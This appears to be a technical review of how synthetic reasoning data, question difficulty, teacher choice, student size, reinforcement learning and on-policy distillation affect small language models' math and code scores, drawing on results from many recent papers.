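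In another comparison, Ding and colleagues separated the effect of the questions from that of the answers by having ScaleQuest's teacher model write new answers to the questions in MetaMath, a set of variations on GSM8K and MATH problems. The new answers raised Qwen2-Math-7B's average score over four tests from 47.8% to 59.3%, close to the 62.9% it reached with ScaleQuest. They raised LLaMA-3-8B's average only from 34.0% to 35.1%, far below the 55.1% it reached with ScaleQuest. Qwen2-Math had much more mathematics in its pre-training, and one plausible explanation is that a model with that background mainly needs good solutions, while a model without it needs questions that cover more of the subject. ScaleQuest is also two and a half times as large as MetaMath, so size may account for part of the gap.

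The OpenThoughts 3 experiments give less support for adding new questions. Guha and colleagues kept the dataset at 31,600 examples and varied the number of answers per question, so the set with 16 answers each had only about 2,000 questions. For science questions, with exact duplicates removed, student models averaged 35.0% over eight tests with one answer per question, 35.8% with four and 36.2% with 16. These differences are barely larger than the noise. For math, four answers worked best and 16 came second. They chose 16 for the full dataset because it yielded more examples from the same questions, but they leave open whether the result holds at other dataset sizes.

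*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* covers a much larger range, with seven datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million math and code examples. The first four grew only through new questions, with one answer each. The later ones also added more answers per question, and the largest had about six for each of its 383,000 questions. NVIDIA's researchers trained every student model until its scores stopped rising, which took five or six epochs, and they kept the distribution of answer lengths similar throughout. Scores still rose with dataset size, which is good evidence that the gains from large sets of reasoning traces don't come only from longer training.

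To compare questions with answers, the researchers fitted a formula to the seven average scores:

$$\text{score} = a \log_2(\text{questions}) + b \log_2(\text{answers per question}) + c$$

They got 4.8 for a and 2.6 for b, and concluded that new questions probably matter more. The evidence is weak because the fit estimates three numbers from seven points, and questions and answers increased together in part of the range. They also rescaled both variables to have the same spread, so the coefficients show the gain per standard deviation rather than per doubling. Since the number of questions varied more, the difference per doubling is probably smaller than it looks.

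The step to the largest dataset is easier to interpret because it nearly doubled the answers per question while the number of questions stayed about the same. The AIME 2025 score rose from 41.3% to 49.3%, so additional answers were still useful.

Most of these findings are compatible if extra answers work well at first and then add little. Chan and colleagues counted a new question as taking twice as many model calls as a new answer, because a model has to write the question too. For the same number of calls, new questions became the better choice at an average of 16 to 18 calls per starting question for their two larger sets, and between 27 and 51 for the set of 100. The six answers per question in AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 are well below this overall range of 16 to 51, the 16 in OpenThoughts 3 are near its lower end, and DART-Math probably exceeds it for many questions.

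The form of the answers also seems to matter. Yu, Liang and colleagues still got good results with 128 reasoning traces per question, far beyond the point where Chan and colleagues would have switched. A reasoning trace can try several approaches, so 128 traces for one problem may differ a lot, while a grade-school problem has fewer sensible short solutions. This would also explain why a wider choice of questions helped so much in Toshniwal and colleagues' experiments with short solutions.

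### Variety at the expense of quality

More variety doesn't help if the added questions are worse. Guha and colleagues tested 27 sources of code questions, ranked them, and built datasets of 31,600 examples from the best one, two, four, eight or sixteen. A model trained on the top two sources averaged 41.3%, compared with 36.4% for the top sixteen. Ding and colleagues, however, got a small gain from mixing questions from two generators. Mistral 7B trained on 400,000 examples averaged 49.8% with questions from one generator, 50.3% with questions from the other, and 52.0% with a mixture.

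These results are compatible. The two generators were about equally good, and one tended to write everyday problems while the other wrote more theoretical ones. Going from two code sources to sixteen, however, replaced most of the good questions with questions from lower-ranked sources. A developer who enlarges a dataset by adding questions from lower-ranked sources could see scores flatten or fall, even though the new questions differ from the old ones.

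### Hard problems help on hard tests

Difficulty matters even when all the problems come from the same collection. In *ScaleDiff*, Pei, Pan and colleagues (2025) started with 558,000 math problems and their reasoning traces. They sorted the problems using a model that reasons at length on problems that seem hard and answers the rest immediately. Its first output token shows whether it will reason at length, so sorting takes little compute. The model classed 192,000 problems as hard and 366,000 as easy.

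Pei and colleagues then trained a model to write more problems like the hard ones. After filtering, this gave them another 1.15 million examples. They used all these sets to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct:

| Training problems | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 192,000 | 40.7 | 33.7 | 90.4 |
| Easy | 366,000 | 43.7 | 38.7 | 91.3 |
| Random | 192,000 | 54.3 | 42.0 | 93.2 |
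| Hard | 192,000 | 62.3 | 44.3 | 93.9 |
| Entire original set | 558,000 | 63.0 | 51.7 | 94.6 |
| Original set plus new hard problems | 1.7 million | 73.0 | 58.7 | 95.2 |

On AIME 2024, training on the hard third of the original data worked almost as well as training on all of it. The 366,000 easy problems nearly tripled the data but added only 0.7 points. The student had not reached its limit, since adding the new hard problems raised the score by another ten points. On AIME 2025, however, the easy problems added seven points, which is a reason not to read too much into one exam.

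In a separate test, Pei and colleagues added new hard problems equal to half, one and two times the original data. Both AIME scores kept rising, but MATH500 did not improve. The student model already scored 94.6% on MATH500, which left little room to improve, so this result doesn't rule out that hard problems can teach easier mathematics.

As in most of the other sweeps, longer training may account for some of the AIME gains. The gains may also be nearing their limit with this teacher, Qwen3-8B, which generated the answers to the new problems. It scored 75.0% on AIME 2024, only two points more than the student.

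Guha and colleagues also found that selecting questions by difficulty works well. They kept either the questions a model rated hardest or those it answered at greatest length. Compared with random selection, the better of these methods raised average scores by about four points for math data and six for code. The late jump in Skywork-Math, after its developers added problems based on harder seeds, may partly reflect the same effect.

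### Bad questions and wrong answers

More examples can lower scores if the questions are faulty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (*AceMath*, 2024) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1.6 million short solutions, and it averaged 64.2% over seven tests. When they added another 500,000 low-quality examples, the average fell to 63.0%, only slightly above the 62.5% it averaged when they removed every example with a synthetic question.

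Some of the low-quality questions were excessively long. Others came from telling a model to make an existing question harder by adding a constraint, which can make the question impossible to solve. In the two-pump problem, the tank takes 3 hours 20 minutes to fill, so adding a condition that it must be full after 3 hours would create a contradiction.

By contrast, Guha and colleagues decided against filtering out wrong answers, because no filter they tried for math, code or science clearly beat keeping every answer. In the math test, they generated 63,200 answers and used various filters to select 31,600 of them. The student averaged 41.6% with a random selection, 40.0% with answers that a GPT model had checked, and 41.9% with all 63,200.

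Chan and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from verifying answers on Spider. The filter also removed about 10% of the questions, presumably among the hardest, because the teacher model never answered them correctly. Liu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in AceMath, where training only on the 800,000 examples whose answers two models agreed on gave 63.6%, slightly less than training on a larger mixture that also contained unchecked answers.

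Student models learn almost as much from wrong traces as from right ones, probably because a wrong answer to a sound question can still contain many useful steps. A contradictory question has no correct answer to reach, so it makes sense to check questions more carefully than answers, at least for mathematics.

In ScaleDiff, filtering raised the student's average from 55.3% to 58.4% with the dataset size fixed at 192,000. This looks like an exception, but the filter also made the dataset harder. Pei and colleagues dropped problems for which the untrained student already gave the teacher's answer, along with repetitive and unfinished traces.

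### The best solver may not be the best teacher

For OpenThoughts 3, Guha and colleagues compared three teacher models on the same questions. DeepSeek-R1 was the usual choice, and it beat QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Yet the student model did better when trained on QwQ's reasoning traces. With 31,600 math examples, it averaged 71.6% on three math tests with QwQ as the teacher, 64.8% with R1 and 49.0% with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Doubling the data usually adds less than the 6.8-point difference between QwQ and R1.

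Nobody has a firm explanation. Pei and colleagues suggest that a small student may have trouble learning from a much larger teacher. In their comparison, Qwen3-235B-A22B was only one point better as a teacher than the far smaller Qwen3-8B. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the smallest of Guha and colleagues' three teachers and did worst. A teacher can also be too weak, like the 0.6-billion-parameter model whose student stopped improving after a few hundred traces. The safest approach is to train a small student on a sample of traces from each candidate teacher before paying for a million.

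### Before calling a curve flat

A scaling curve isolates the effect of dataset size only if the student, teacher, question sources, mix of difficulty and filters stay the same. Each student should also train until further passes over the data stop helping, as in AceReason-Nemotron 1.1.

Suppose a dataset has 16 answers to each question. A random half of the examples will include nearly every question, with about eight answers each, so comparing it with the full set mostly measures the value of more answers. To measure the value of more questions, a researcher should instead compare the full set with one that has half the questions and all 16 answers to each.

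Even a carefully measured plateau may apply only to one data recipe. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, scores stayed flat over more than three doublings of the data when the added examples were new answers to the same 100 questions, but at 100,000 examples the student trained on new questions scored 21 points higher. One way to test for this is to train one more student at the largest data size, replacing half of its data with new questions, harder problems or another teacher's answers. A clearly higher score would mean that the original recipe was limiting the gains.

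## Do hard problems need a larger model rather than more data?

Very small student models seem to need more parameters, but above roughly 7 billion, size is only one of several ways to raise scores on hard problems. Qin and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter student barely improved on olympiad problems when its training data more than doubled, while a 3-billion-parameter student trained on the same examples scored more than twice as high. But other students have beaten models two to five times their size with better pre-training or better data.

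### What exactly is the claim?

The moderate claim is that moving to the next model size raises scores on hard tests more than any feasible increase in data would. Feasible might mean up to about 100 million examples, since Nanbeige's experiment, the largest so far, stopped at 35 million. The strong claim is that a small student model could never catch up with a larger one, however much data it had.

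The strong form matches the additive formula that Qin and colleagues started from, in which more data never removes A/Nᵅ, the error caused by a model's limited size. However, a 2024 study of fine-tuning, which *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) summarizes, found a multiplicative relationship between data and model size. In a law of that kind, the two share one term:

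$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E$$

Making the model k times larger then has the same effect as multiplying the data by k to the power α/β. So a small student can match any larger one if it is trained on enough data, and the only obstacle is the cost of that data.

### One dataset and three model sizes

The scores of Qin and colleagues' three Llama students at the two largest dataset sizes give a rough estimate of how much more data a smaller model would need to match a larger one. The last column shows how many more times a student's dataset would have to double, at the student's own measured rate of improvement, to reach the score that the next larger student got with 7.4 million examples.

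| Test | Student | 3.2 million examples | 7.4 million | Gain per doubling | Doublings to match the next size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1B | 45.7 | 50.4 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| GSM8K | 3B | 78.1 | 80.7 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 88.4 | 92.1 | 3.1 | – |
| MATH | 1B | 32.9 | 37.4 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| MATH | 3B | 54.3 | 60.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| MATH | 8B | 66.1 | 71.3 | 4.3 | – |
| OlympiadBench | 1B | 7.6 | 8.3 | 0.6 | 23.5 |
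| OlympiadBench | 3B | 17.5 | 21.9 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 8B | 30.2 | 33.0 | 2.3 | – |

On OlympiadBench, the 1B student would need more than 23 doublings of its data, or nearly 90 trillion examples, to match the 3B student. Nobody is going to generate that many, so on this benchmark hard problems do seem to need a larger model rather than more data.

The 3B student would need only about three doublings of its data, to some 60 million examples, to match the 8B student. That is feasible but expensive. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training the 3B student on 60 million examples would take about three times as much compute as training the 8B student on 7.4 million. The developer would also need more than 50 million extra answers from a 72-billion-parameter teacher. In return, each use of the smaller model would cost less.

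These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because each rate is calculated from only two scores. The estimate of 23 doublings depends on a gain of 0.7 points, and even with 1,000 test problems, a score of 8% has a standard error of nearly a point. If the 1B student had scored one point higher at 7.4 million examples, the estimate would be nine doublings. If it had scored one point lower, it would seem to get worse with more data and never catch up.

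The 1B student's rate would probably also rise later, as it often does on problems with many steps. The student gained 3.7 points per doubling on MATH, which suggests it was already getting better at single steps.

The exchange rates also give little support to the idea that size matters more as problems get harder. Moving from 3B to 8B is worth about three doublings of the data on OlympiadBench but more than five on GSM8K, the easiest of the tests. The GSM8K figure may be higher because the 3B student had few errors left to fix there and so improved slowly with more data. Only the 1B student's OlympiadBench result fits the idea well.

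Better data can also outweigh a much larger difference in size. The 8B student scored 33.0% on OlympiadBench, compared with 29.6% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Meta's own chat model with 70 billion parameters. The 70B model still scored higher on GSM8K and on Minerva, another math test.

### Reasoning traces at four sizes

For reasoning traces rather than short solutions, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides the best-known comparison. DeepSeek trained students of several sizes on the same 800,000 examples from R1, using only SFT. NVIDIA has since trained students of the same four sizes on two larger datasets. NVIDIA's *OpenMathReasoning* contains about 5.5 million mathematical examples, and NVIDIA's *OpenReasoning* contains 5 million in mathematics, code and science from a newer version of R1. These are the scores on AIME 2024:

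| Student size | DeepSeek, 800,000 examples | OpenMathReasoning, 5.5 million | OpenReasoning, 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28.9 | 61.6 | 55.5 |
| 7B | 55.5 | 74.8 | 84.7 |
| 14B | 69.7 | 76.3 | 87.8 |
| 32B | 72.6 | 76.5 | 89.2 |

With DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples, going from a 7B to a 14B student model added 14 points on AIME. Other students have gained about four points for each doubling of their traces, so matching that gain with more data would take about three and a half doublings, or roughly 9 million examples. Developers have already trained on more than that. Going from 14B to 32B added only three points, less than one doubling of the data usually adds.

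NVIDIA's smallest student model, with 1.5B parameters, is strong evidence against the claim that hard problems need a larger model rather than more data. It scored 61.6% on AIME 2024 and 49.5% on AIME 2025, while DeepSeek's 7B student scored 54.4% and 38.6% in NVIDIA's own tests. On 196 problems from HMMT, a contest run by Harvard and MIT students, NVIDIA's model scored 39.9%, the same as DeepSeek's 32B student, which has over 20 times as many parameters.

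NVIDIA's 1.5B student scored 35 points higher on AIME 2024 than DeepSeek's student of the same size, and the number of examples can't explain most of that gap. NVIDIA's dataset is less than three doublings larger than DeepSeek's, which would normally add about 11 points. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) describe building NVIDIA's data for a math competition. They took problems from an online forum, left out its middle-school section, and had two teachers, R1 and QwQ-32B, write 3.2 million traces, with more for harder problems. The rest of the data teaches the student to use Python and to choose between several solutions. DeepSeek's examples cover other subjects too, so its students had less practice in competition mathematics.

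NVIDIA's math students also barely improved with size above 7B. A weak teacher can limit the gains from a larger model, just as it can limit the gains from more data, so this plateau may be due to the teachers, which scored only 78% and 79% on AIME 2024. In OpenReasoning, where the teacher was stronger, scores kept rising up to 32B.

The 1.5B student, however, did worse when trained on OpenReasoning than on the math-only data, while the 7B student did ten points better. The smaller student may not have had enough capacity for three subjects at once, or the newer teacher's traces may have been too difficult for it to imitate. These results can't separate the two explanations because the teacher and the mix of subjects changed together.

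In OpenReasoning, increasing the student's size from 7B to 32B reduced errors by about the same proportion on a harder contest as on an easier one. The larger student made 29% fewer errors on AIME 2024 and 28% fewer on the harder February 2025 HMMT. The score rose by more points on HMMT (10.3, compared with 4.5 on AIME) because the 7B student made more than twice as many errors there.

The evidence for the claim is stronger on science questions. Going from 7B to 14B parameters added about ten points on GPQA Diamond in both DeepSeek's series and OpenReasoning. Multiplying the OpenThoughts 3 data by 12 added less than three points. A larger model may retain more of the facts these questions require, though a dataset with more science in it might have raised scores more than the OpenThoughts 3 data did.

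### Does the gap between sizes close with more data?

A large difference between model sizes may only show that the smaller student has not seen enough examples. In *SCALE* (2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues had QwQ split math problems into smaller ones and reason at length only about the hard parts. They kept 800 of the resulting traces and used them to fine-tune four chat models:

| Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 after |
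|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 13.8 | 27.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17.9 | 53.3 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 17.9 | 54.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama3.3-70B-Instruct | 24.6 | 63.5 | 44.8 |

With only 800 examples, the 32B student was 26 points ahead of the 14B student on AIME 2024. With DeepSeek's 800,000, the gap was three points. On AIME 2025, the gap was 19 points with 800 examples and about three with 800,000, by NVIDIA's measurements. The teachers and training methods differed, and DeepSeek's larger students were getting close to R1's own score, but the contrast is so large that the amount of data is a likely cause. A larger model seems to need far fewer examples to reach a given score, but this advantage shrinks as the data grows.

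Xiao and colleagues see diminishing returns to model size above 32B, because the 72B student beat the 32B student by less than a point on AIME 2024. This evidence is weak. The 72B student was eight points ahead on AIME 2025. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, the standard error of such a difference is about four to seven points, so the results are compatible with either no benefit or a substantial benefit from the extra 40 billion parameters.

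Large student models also keep improving with more data. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports that scores on science and general reasoning tests rose consistently when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct trained on more than 1,000 traces. With 100,000 traces, it scored higher than DeepSeek's 70B student on three of these tests, even though DeepSeek used the same teacher and more examples. So a developer who switches to a larger model still has reason to make more data and choose it carefully.

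### Can a student be too small for long traces?

The smallest models may not benefit from training on reasoning traces at all. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied both model size and the amount of data, fine-tuning nine chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 8,000 to 220,000 traces from R1. They averaged the scores on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500.

After 8,000 traces, even the 14B student had dropped from 50% to 45%. It was well above its starting score after 16,000 traces and reached 66% after 32,000, compared with 53% for the 7B student. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 traces to get slightly above its starting score. Two models were still below their starting scores after 220,000 traces: Qwen2.5-0.5B had fallen from 14% to 11%, and Gemma-3-1B from 24% to 15%.

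Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to accumulated errors. After training on 8,000 traces, the share of the Qwen students' responses that included self-checking rose from below 5% to about 75%, and those responses were much longer. On simple arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations, Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, while its accuracy fell by 30%. It often wrote "wait" and restated an equation, then made a similar mistake. The students had apparently learned to write long answers before they learned to check them properly, and longer answers have more places for errors to occur.

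Short training could explain part of this. The 14B student of Xiao and colleagues improved on all three of their tests after only 800 traces, so a model of that size does not have to get worse after 8,000. Luo and colleagues also cut responses off at 16,384 tokens, which lowers the score of a student that has not yet learned to end its responses. These explanations are less convincing for the 0.5B model, because 220,000 traces should be enough to teach it to stop.

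Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that students of up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from long traces or from larger teachers. They recommend training these students on shorter, simpler solutions or on a mixture of short and long ones. But as *Through the Valley* points out, their evidence comes from small datasets of around 8,000 examples. NVIDIA's 1.5B student learned very well from millions of long traces, so the recommendation may hold only when data is scarce.

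Long traces also use computing power that a developer could put into a larger student. In *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025), one teacher answered the same prompts with and without reasoning, and the traces were 5 to 20 times as long as the ordinary answers. For the same amount of computing, training on traces was among the best options only for students of at least 7 billion parameters, and only on open-ended tasks. Otherwise, a larger student trained on ordinary answers did as well or better. This supports the claim that hard problems need a larger model when the computing budget is fixed, although mixing in 25% to 50% reasoning data gave most of the improvement in accuracy with much less computing.

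### Hard problems and strong teachers

The value of hard training problems can also depend on the student's size. In *MathSmith*, Zhan, Lai and colleagues (2025) built problems from random combinations of advanced mathematical concepts. They trained the problem-writing model to favour problems that made a solver reason for longer but still reach a consistent answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models of several sizes on 50,000 of these problems and compared them with students trained on 50,000 problems from other datasets.

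On OlympiadBench, the 1.7B and 4B students did slightly worse with MathSmith's problems than with the others, while larger students did better with MathSmith's. For Qwen3-8B, the advantage widened as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 200,000 examples. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the capacity to learn from such complex problems. This is plausible, but they tried only one dataset size with the small students. Like the students in *Through the Valley*, these might have caught up with more examples.

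A strong teacher could cause similar trouble. *AgentArk* (2026) trained students on reasoning from groups of agents that all ran on Qwen3-32B. The 8B student benefited modestly from larger groups, while the 0.6B student soon stopped improving, and more data did not reliably raise its scores. However, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that a mismatch between student and teacher was not consistently the main problem. When one teacher was much better than another, its advantages outweighed any difficulty the student had in learning from it. A developer should first check that training improves the student at all, since some experiments on this question left out the student's original score.

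Researchers have sometimes been too quick to blame a small model's size for poor results on hard problems. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) report a "capacity boundary" in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of giving it solutions to copy. Adding the hardest MATH problems to the training set did not help, and the 1.5B model scored less than 40% on their selection from MATH. DeepSeek's 1.5B student model scored 83.9% on MATH500 after supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples. The two test sets are not identical, but a gap this large shows that the first model's size was not what kept its score below 40%. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ with millions of synthetic examples.

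### When a smaller base model wins

Pre-training can matter more than parameter count. To test its own base model, the Nanbeige laboratory fine-tuned it alongside two Qwen3 base models on 500,000 examples from each of three public datasets. The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* gives these scores:

| Fine-tuning data | Exam | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Nanbeige4-3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
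| Nemotron-Post-Training-V1 | AIME 2024 | 24.6 | 37.9 | 52.9 |
| Nemotron-Post-Training-V1 | AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 29.6 | 40.8 |
| Ring-Lite-SFT | AIME 2024 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Ring-Lite-SFT | AIME 2025 | 31.3 | 35.8 | 45.3 |
| OpenThoughts 3 | AIME 2024 | 52.9 | 60.4 | 62.4 |
| OpenThoughts 3 | AIME 2025 | 42.1 | 47.1 | 49.2 |

The 3B model outscored a model with more than twice as many parameters in every comparison. All the students trained for two epochs with the same settings. The lead was as large as 15 points with the Nemotron data but only about two points with OpenThoughts 3, which is too small to be sure of with 30 problems. It seems good fine-tuning data can make up for some of the difference in pre-training.

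Within the Qwen3 series, going from 4B to 8B still added between 4.5 and 13 points. At the usual rate on AIME, matching that gain would take between one and three doublings of the data, which is again easily achievable.

Nanbeige's result is consistent with synthetic data being important. The laboratory pre-trained its model on 23 trillion tokens, of which 15%, or about 3.5 trillion, were synthetic. That is hundreds of times as many tokens as in 500,000 OpenThoughts examples. The small model may have won partly because it had already been trained on a great deal of the kind of data, such as reasoning traces, that developers usually add later. If so, its result suggests that a 3-billion-parameter model can learn from far more such data than most student models get.

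Another comparison shows that parameter count is a poor measure of a student model's ability before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the same 800,000 examples, DeepSeek's 70B student, based on Llama, scored 70.0% on AIME 2024, and its 14B student, based on Qwen, scored 69.7%.

In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), two students of similar size differed in their pre-training. DeepSeek-Math-7B, which had seen much more mathematics, was six points ahead of Llama-3.1-8B after 16,500 examples but less than a point ahead after 88,900. The Llama model may have improved more because it had more left to learn, not because it was better at using data. Students of different sizes can also have different scaling curves because of what they learned before fine-tuning.

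This makes Qin and colleagues' results harder to interpret. They suggest that the 8B model's better starting point may come from both its greater capacity and its more extensive pre-training. The 3B and 8B students had the same fitted exponent, so Qin and colleagues conclude that the two differed mainly in starting point and inherent capacity, not in how efficiently they learned from new data. When Gudibande and colleagues argued in 2023 for better base models instead of more imitation data, "better" could likewise have meant larger, better trained or both.

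To separate the effects of model size and pre-training, a researcher would need to pre-train models of several sizes on the same text, and several copies of one size on different amounts of text. Each would then train on, say, 50,000, 500,000 and 5 million traces from one strong teacher until its scores stopped rising. None of the experiments above did all of this, and it would take a lot of compute. A developer whose small student has stopped improving can instead fine-tune a different base model of the same size on the same data, which takes much less. If the new student scores much higher, the old one's parameter count was not the limit.

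## What other training still raises scores when more examples add little?

Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation can both raise a student's score, without making the model larger, when further gains from imitation would take much more training. Both train the student on answers it wrote itself. In the best-known comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after imitating larger models. Starting from that model, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6%, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4%. A scaling curve may therefore flatten because imitation, or one teacher, has reached its limit, rather than because the model has. But on-policy distillation can easily fail, and several papers from 2026 describe runs in which it had no effect or made the student worse.

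### How small mistakes compound

During SFT, the student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, but during a test it predicts from its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, the text so far no longer resembles its training data, so another mistake becomes more likely.

*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) cites a classical result on imitation that, with an error rate of ε per step, the total error over H steps can grow in proportion to εH². The square arises when the student can't recover from a mistake, so every later step is wrong too. With a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step, such a student gets about 5 steps wrong on average in a 100-step answer and about 19 in a 200-step answer. If it recovered from each mistake immediately,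 the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

This is a worst case. Reasoning traces contain false starts and corrections, so a student model that imitates them does see some examples of recovering from mistakes. But those are the teacher's mistakes, and a small student makes different ones. Another million traces from the same teacher would do little to teach the student to recover from its own.

One remedy still uses SFT. In *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), the student attempts a problem, and the teacher continues from the last point before the attempt went wrong. The training example includes the student's flawed steps, a word such as "However", and then the teacher's correction. The student practices recovering from its own mistakes, but a developer has to make new data for each student.

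### Reinforcement learning gives one grade per answer

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs problems and an answer key, but no written solutions. The student attempts each problem several times and a program marks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. Microsoft AI and Luo and colleagues both use versions of a method called GRPO, which gives attempt i the weight

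$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

In the simplest case, the reward Rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, so a failed attempt's good steps become less likely along with its bad ones. If all eight attempts fail, there is nothing to compare, and the student learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore drop problems that the student always fails or always solves. Microsoft AI kept only problems that its model solved in 10% to 80% of attempts.

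### On-policy distillation gives one grade per token

On-policy distillation keeps the student's own answers but replaces the answer key with a teacher. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Training minimizes

$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P_S}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{P_S(r_t \mid q, r_{<t})}{P_T(r_t \mid q, r_{<t})}\right]$$

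Here q is the question, r is an answer written by the student, and r_<t is the part of r before token t. P_S and P_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token. The loss measures how much more likely each token was for the student than for the teacher, averaged over the student's own answers. A token adds 2.5 if the student gave it 60% and the teacher 5%, and nothing if both gave it 60%.

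This quantity is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Ordinary SFT corresponds to the forward version, which averages over the teacher's answers instead.

In an example from Thinking Machines, the student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, when the right answer was zero because the ice melts. The teacher's probabilities penalized the tokens that began each error in reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the text before it. Reinforcement learning would have given all these tokens the same negative weight. The method also takes little compute for such detailed feedback, since the teacher only has to read the student's answer once instead of writing its own.

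### The same model after imitation, with and without practice

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods from the same starting point. Alibaba's Qwen team first trained its 8-billion-parameter model on responses from larger Qwen3 models. It then continued from that version in two separate runs, both limited to mathematics and code questions:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours for the added stage |
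|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher on every test with about a tenth of the compute. Imitation typically adds four points on AIME with each doubling of the data, so matching the 19-point gain from on-policy distillation would have taken nearly five doublings.

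The Qwen team doesn't report how many examples the imitation stage used or whether the score had stopped rising, so the table doesn't show that further training got past a plateau. The 1,800 hours also exclude the compute used to train the teacher, which had gone through extensive reinforcement learning. A developer without such a teacher would have to train one first.

The report also suggests that on-policy distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve, but the evidence is thin. After imitation alone, the model solved 90.0% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left that figure unchanged, and on-policy distillation raised it to 93.3%, a difference of one problem. The gain on AIME 2025 was also one problem. Most of the improvement on both exams came from solving problems more reliably.

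Thinking Machines tried on-policy distillation on its student model, which had reached 60% on AIME 2024 after training on 400,000 OpenThoughts 3 examples. By extrapolation, reaching 70% by imitation would have taken about 2 million examples, or 1.6 million more. On-policy distillation reached 70% in about 150 steps with 77,000 questions. The student answered each question four times, so it trained on about 300,000 answers. The company estimates that this took a ninth of the computing that imitation would have needed, or a thirtieth if imitation's total includes generating the teacher's traces.

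The savings depend on that extrapolation, but the teacher in this run was Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size built on the same base model. So 60% was far below what an 8-billion-parameter model can reach, even though each further point had become hard to gain through imitation.

The student could also learn from very few questions, at least when its teacher was a similar model. In another experiment, Thinking Machines improved Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then used the improved version to teach the original. The student matched its teacher on AIME in fewer than 10 training steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. It came close to the teacher's score even when it practised on a single question, answering it 5,120 times.

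### Reinforcement learning after 300,000 examples

After training the AgentMath student on the 300,000 tool-using traces, Luo and colleagues improved it further without a teacher, using reinforcement learning on 42,000 problems. They excluded problems that the student solved in all eight trial attempts. The student's score rose from 78.4% to 89.8% on AIME 2024 and from 72.2% to 84.7% on AIME 2025. If the student had kept improving at its earlier rate, the same gains would have taken about 1.7 million traces.

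Some of the improvement may come from longer responses. During this stage, Luo and colleagues raised the response limit from 48,000 to 96,000 tokens, and the average response grew from 24,000 to 30,000. Reinforcement learning also improved scores without access to Python. On AIME 2024, it raised a student model trained on 20,000 text-only traces from 57.1% to 68.7%, and one trained on 20,000 tool-using traces from 60.5% to 76.2%.

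Imitation alone can achieve more than 78.4%. DeepSeek trained the same base model to imitate the newer R1, and it scored 86.0% on AIME 2024 and 76.3% on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning still raised AgentMath above both scores, by a wider margin on AIME 2025.

### MAI-Thinking-1 had no outside teacher

MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 without being trained to imitate another company's model at any stage. Microsoft AI kept model-written text out of pre-training and began reinforcement learning from a version that had not been trained on reasoning traces. Scores then rose roughly log-linearly over thousands of training steps. The team raised the response limit in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The model has a trillion parameters, with 35 billion active for each token, so its results are little evidence of what a small student model could do this way.

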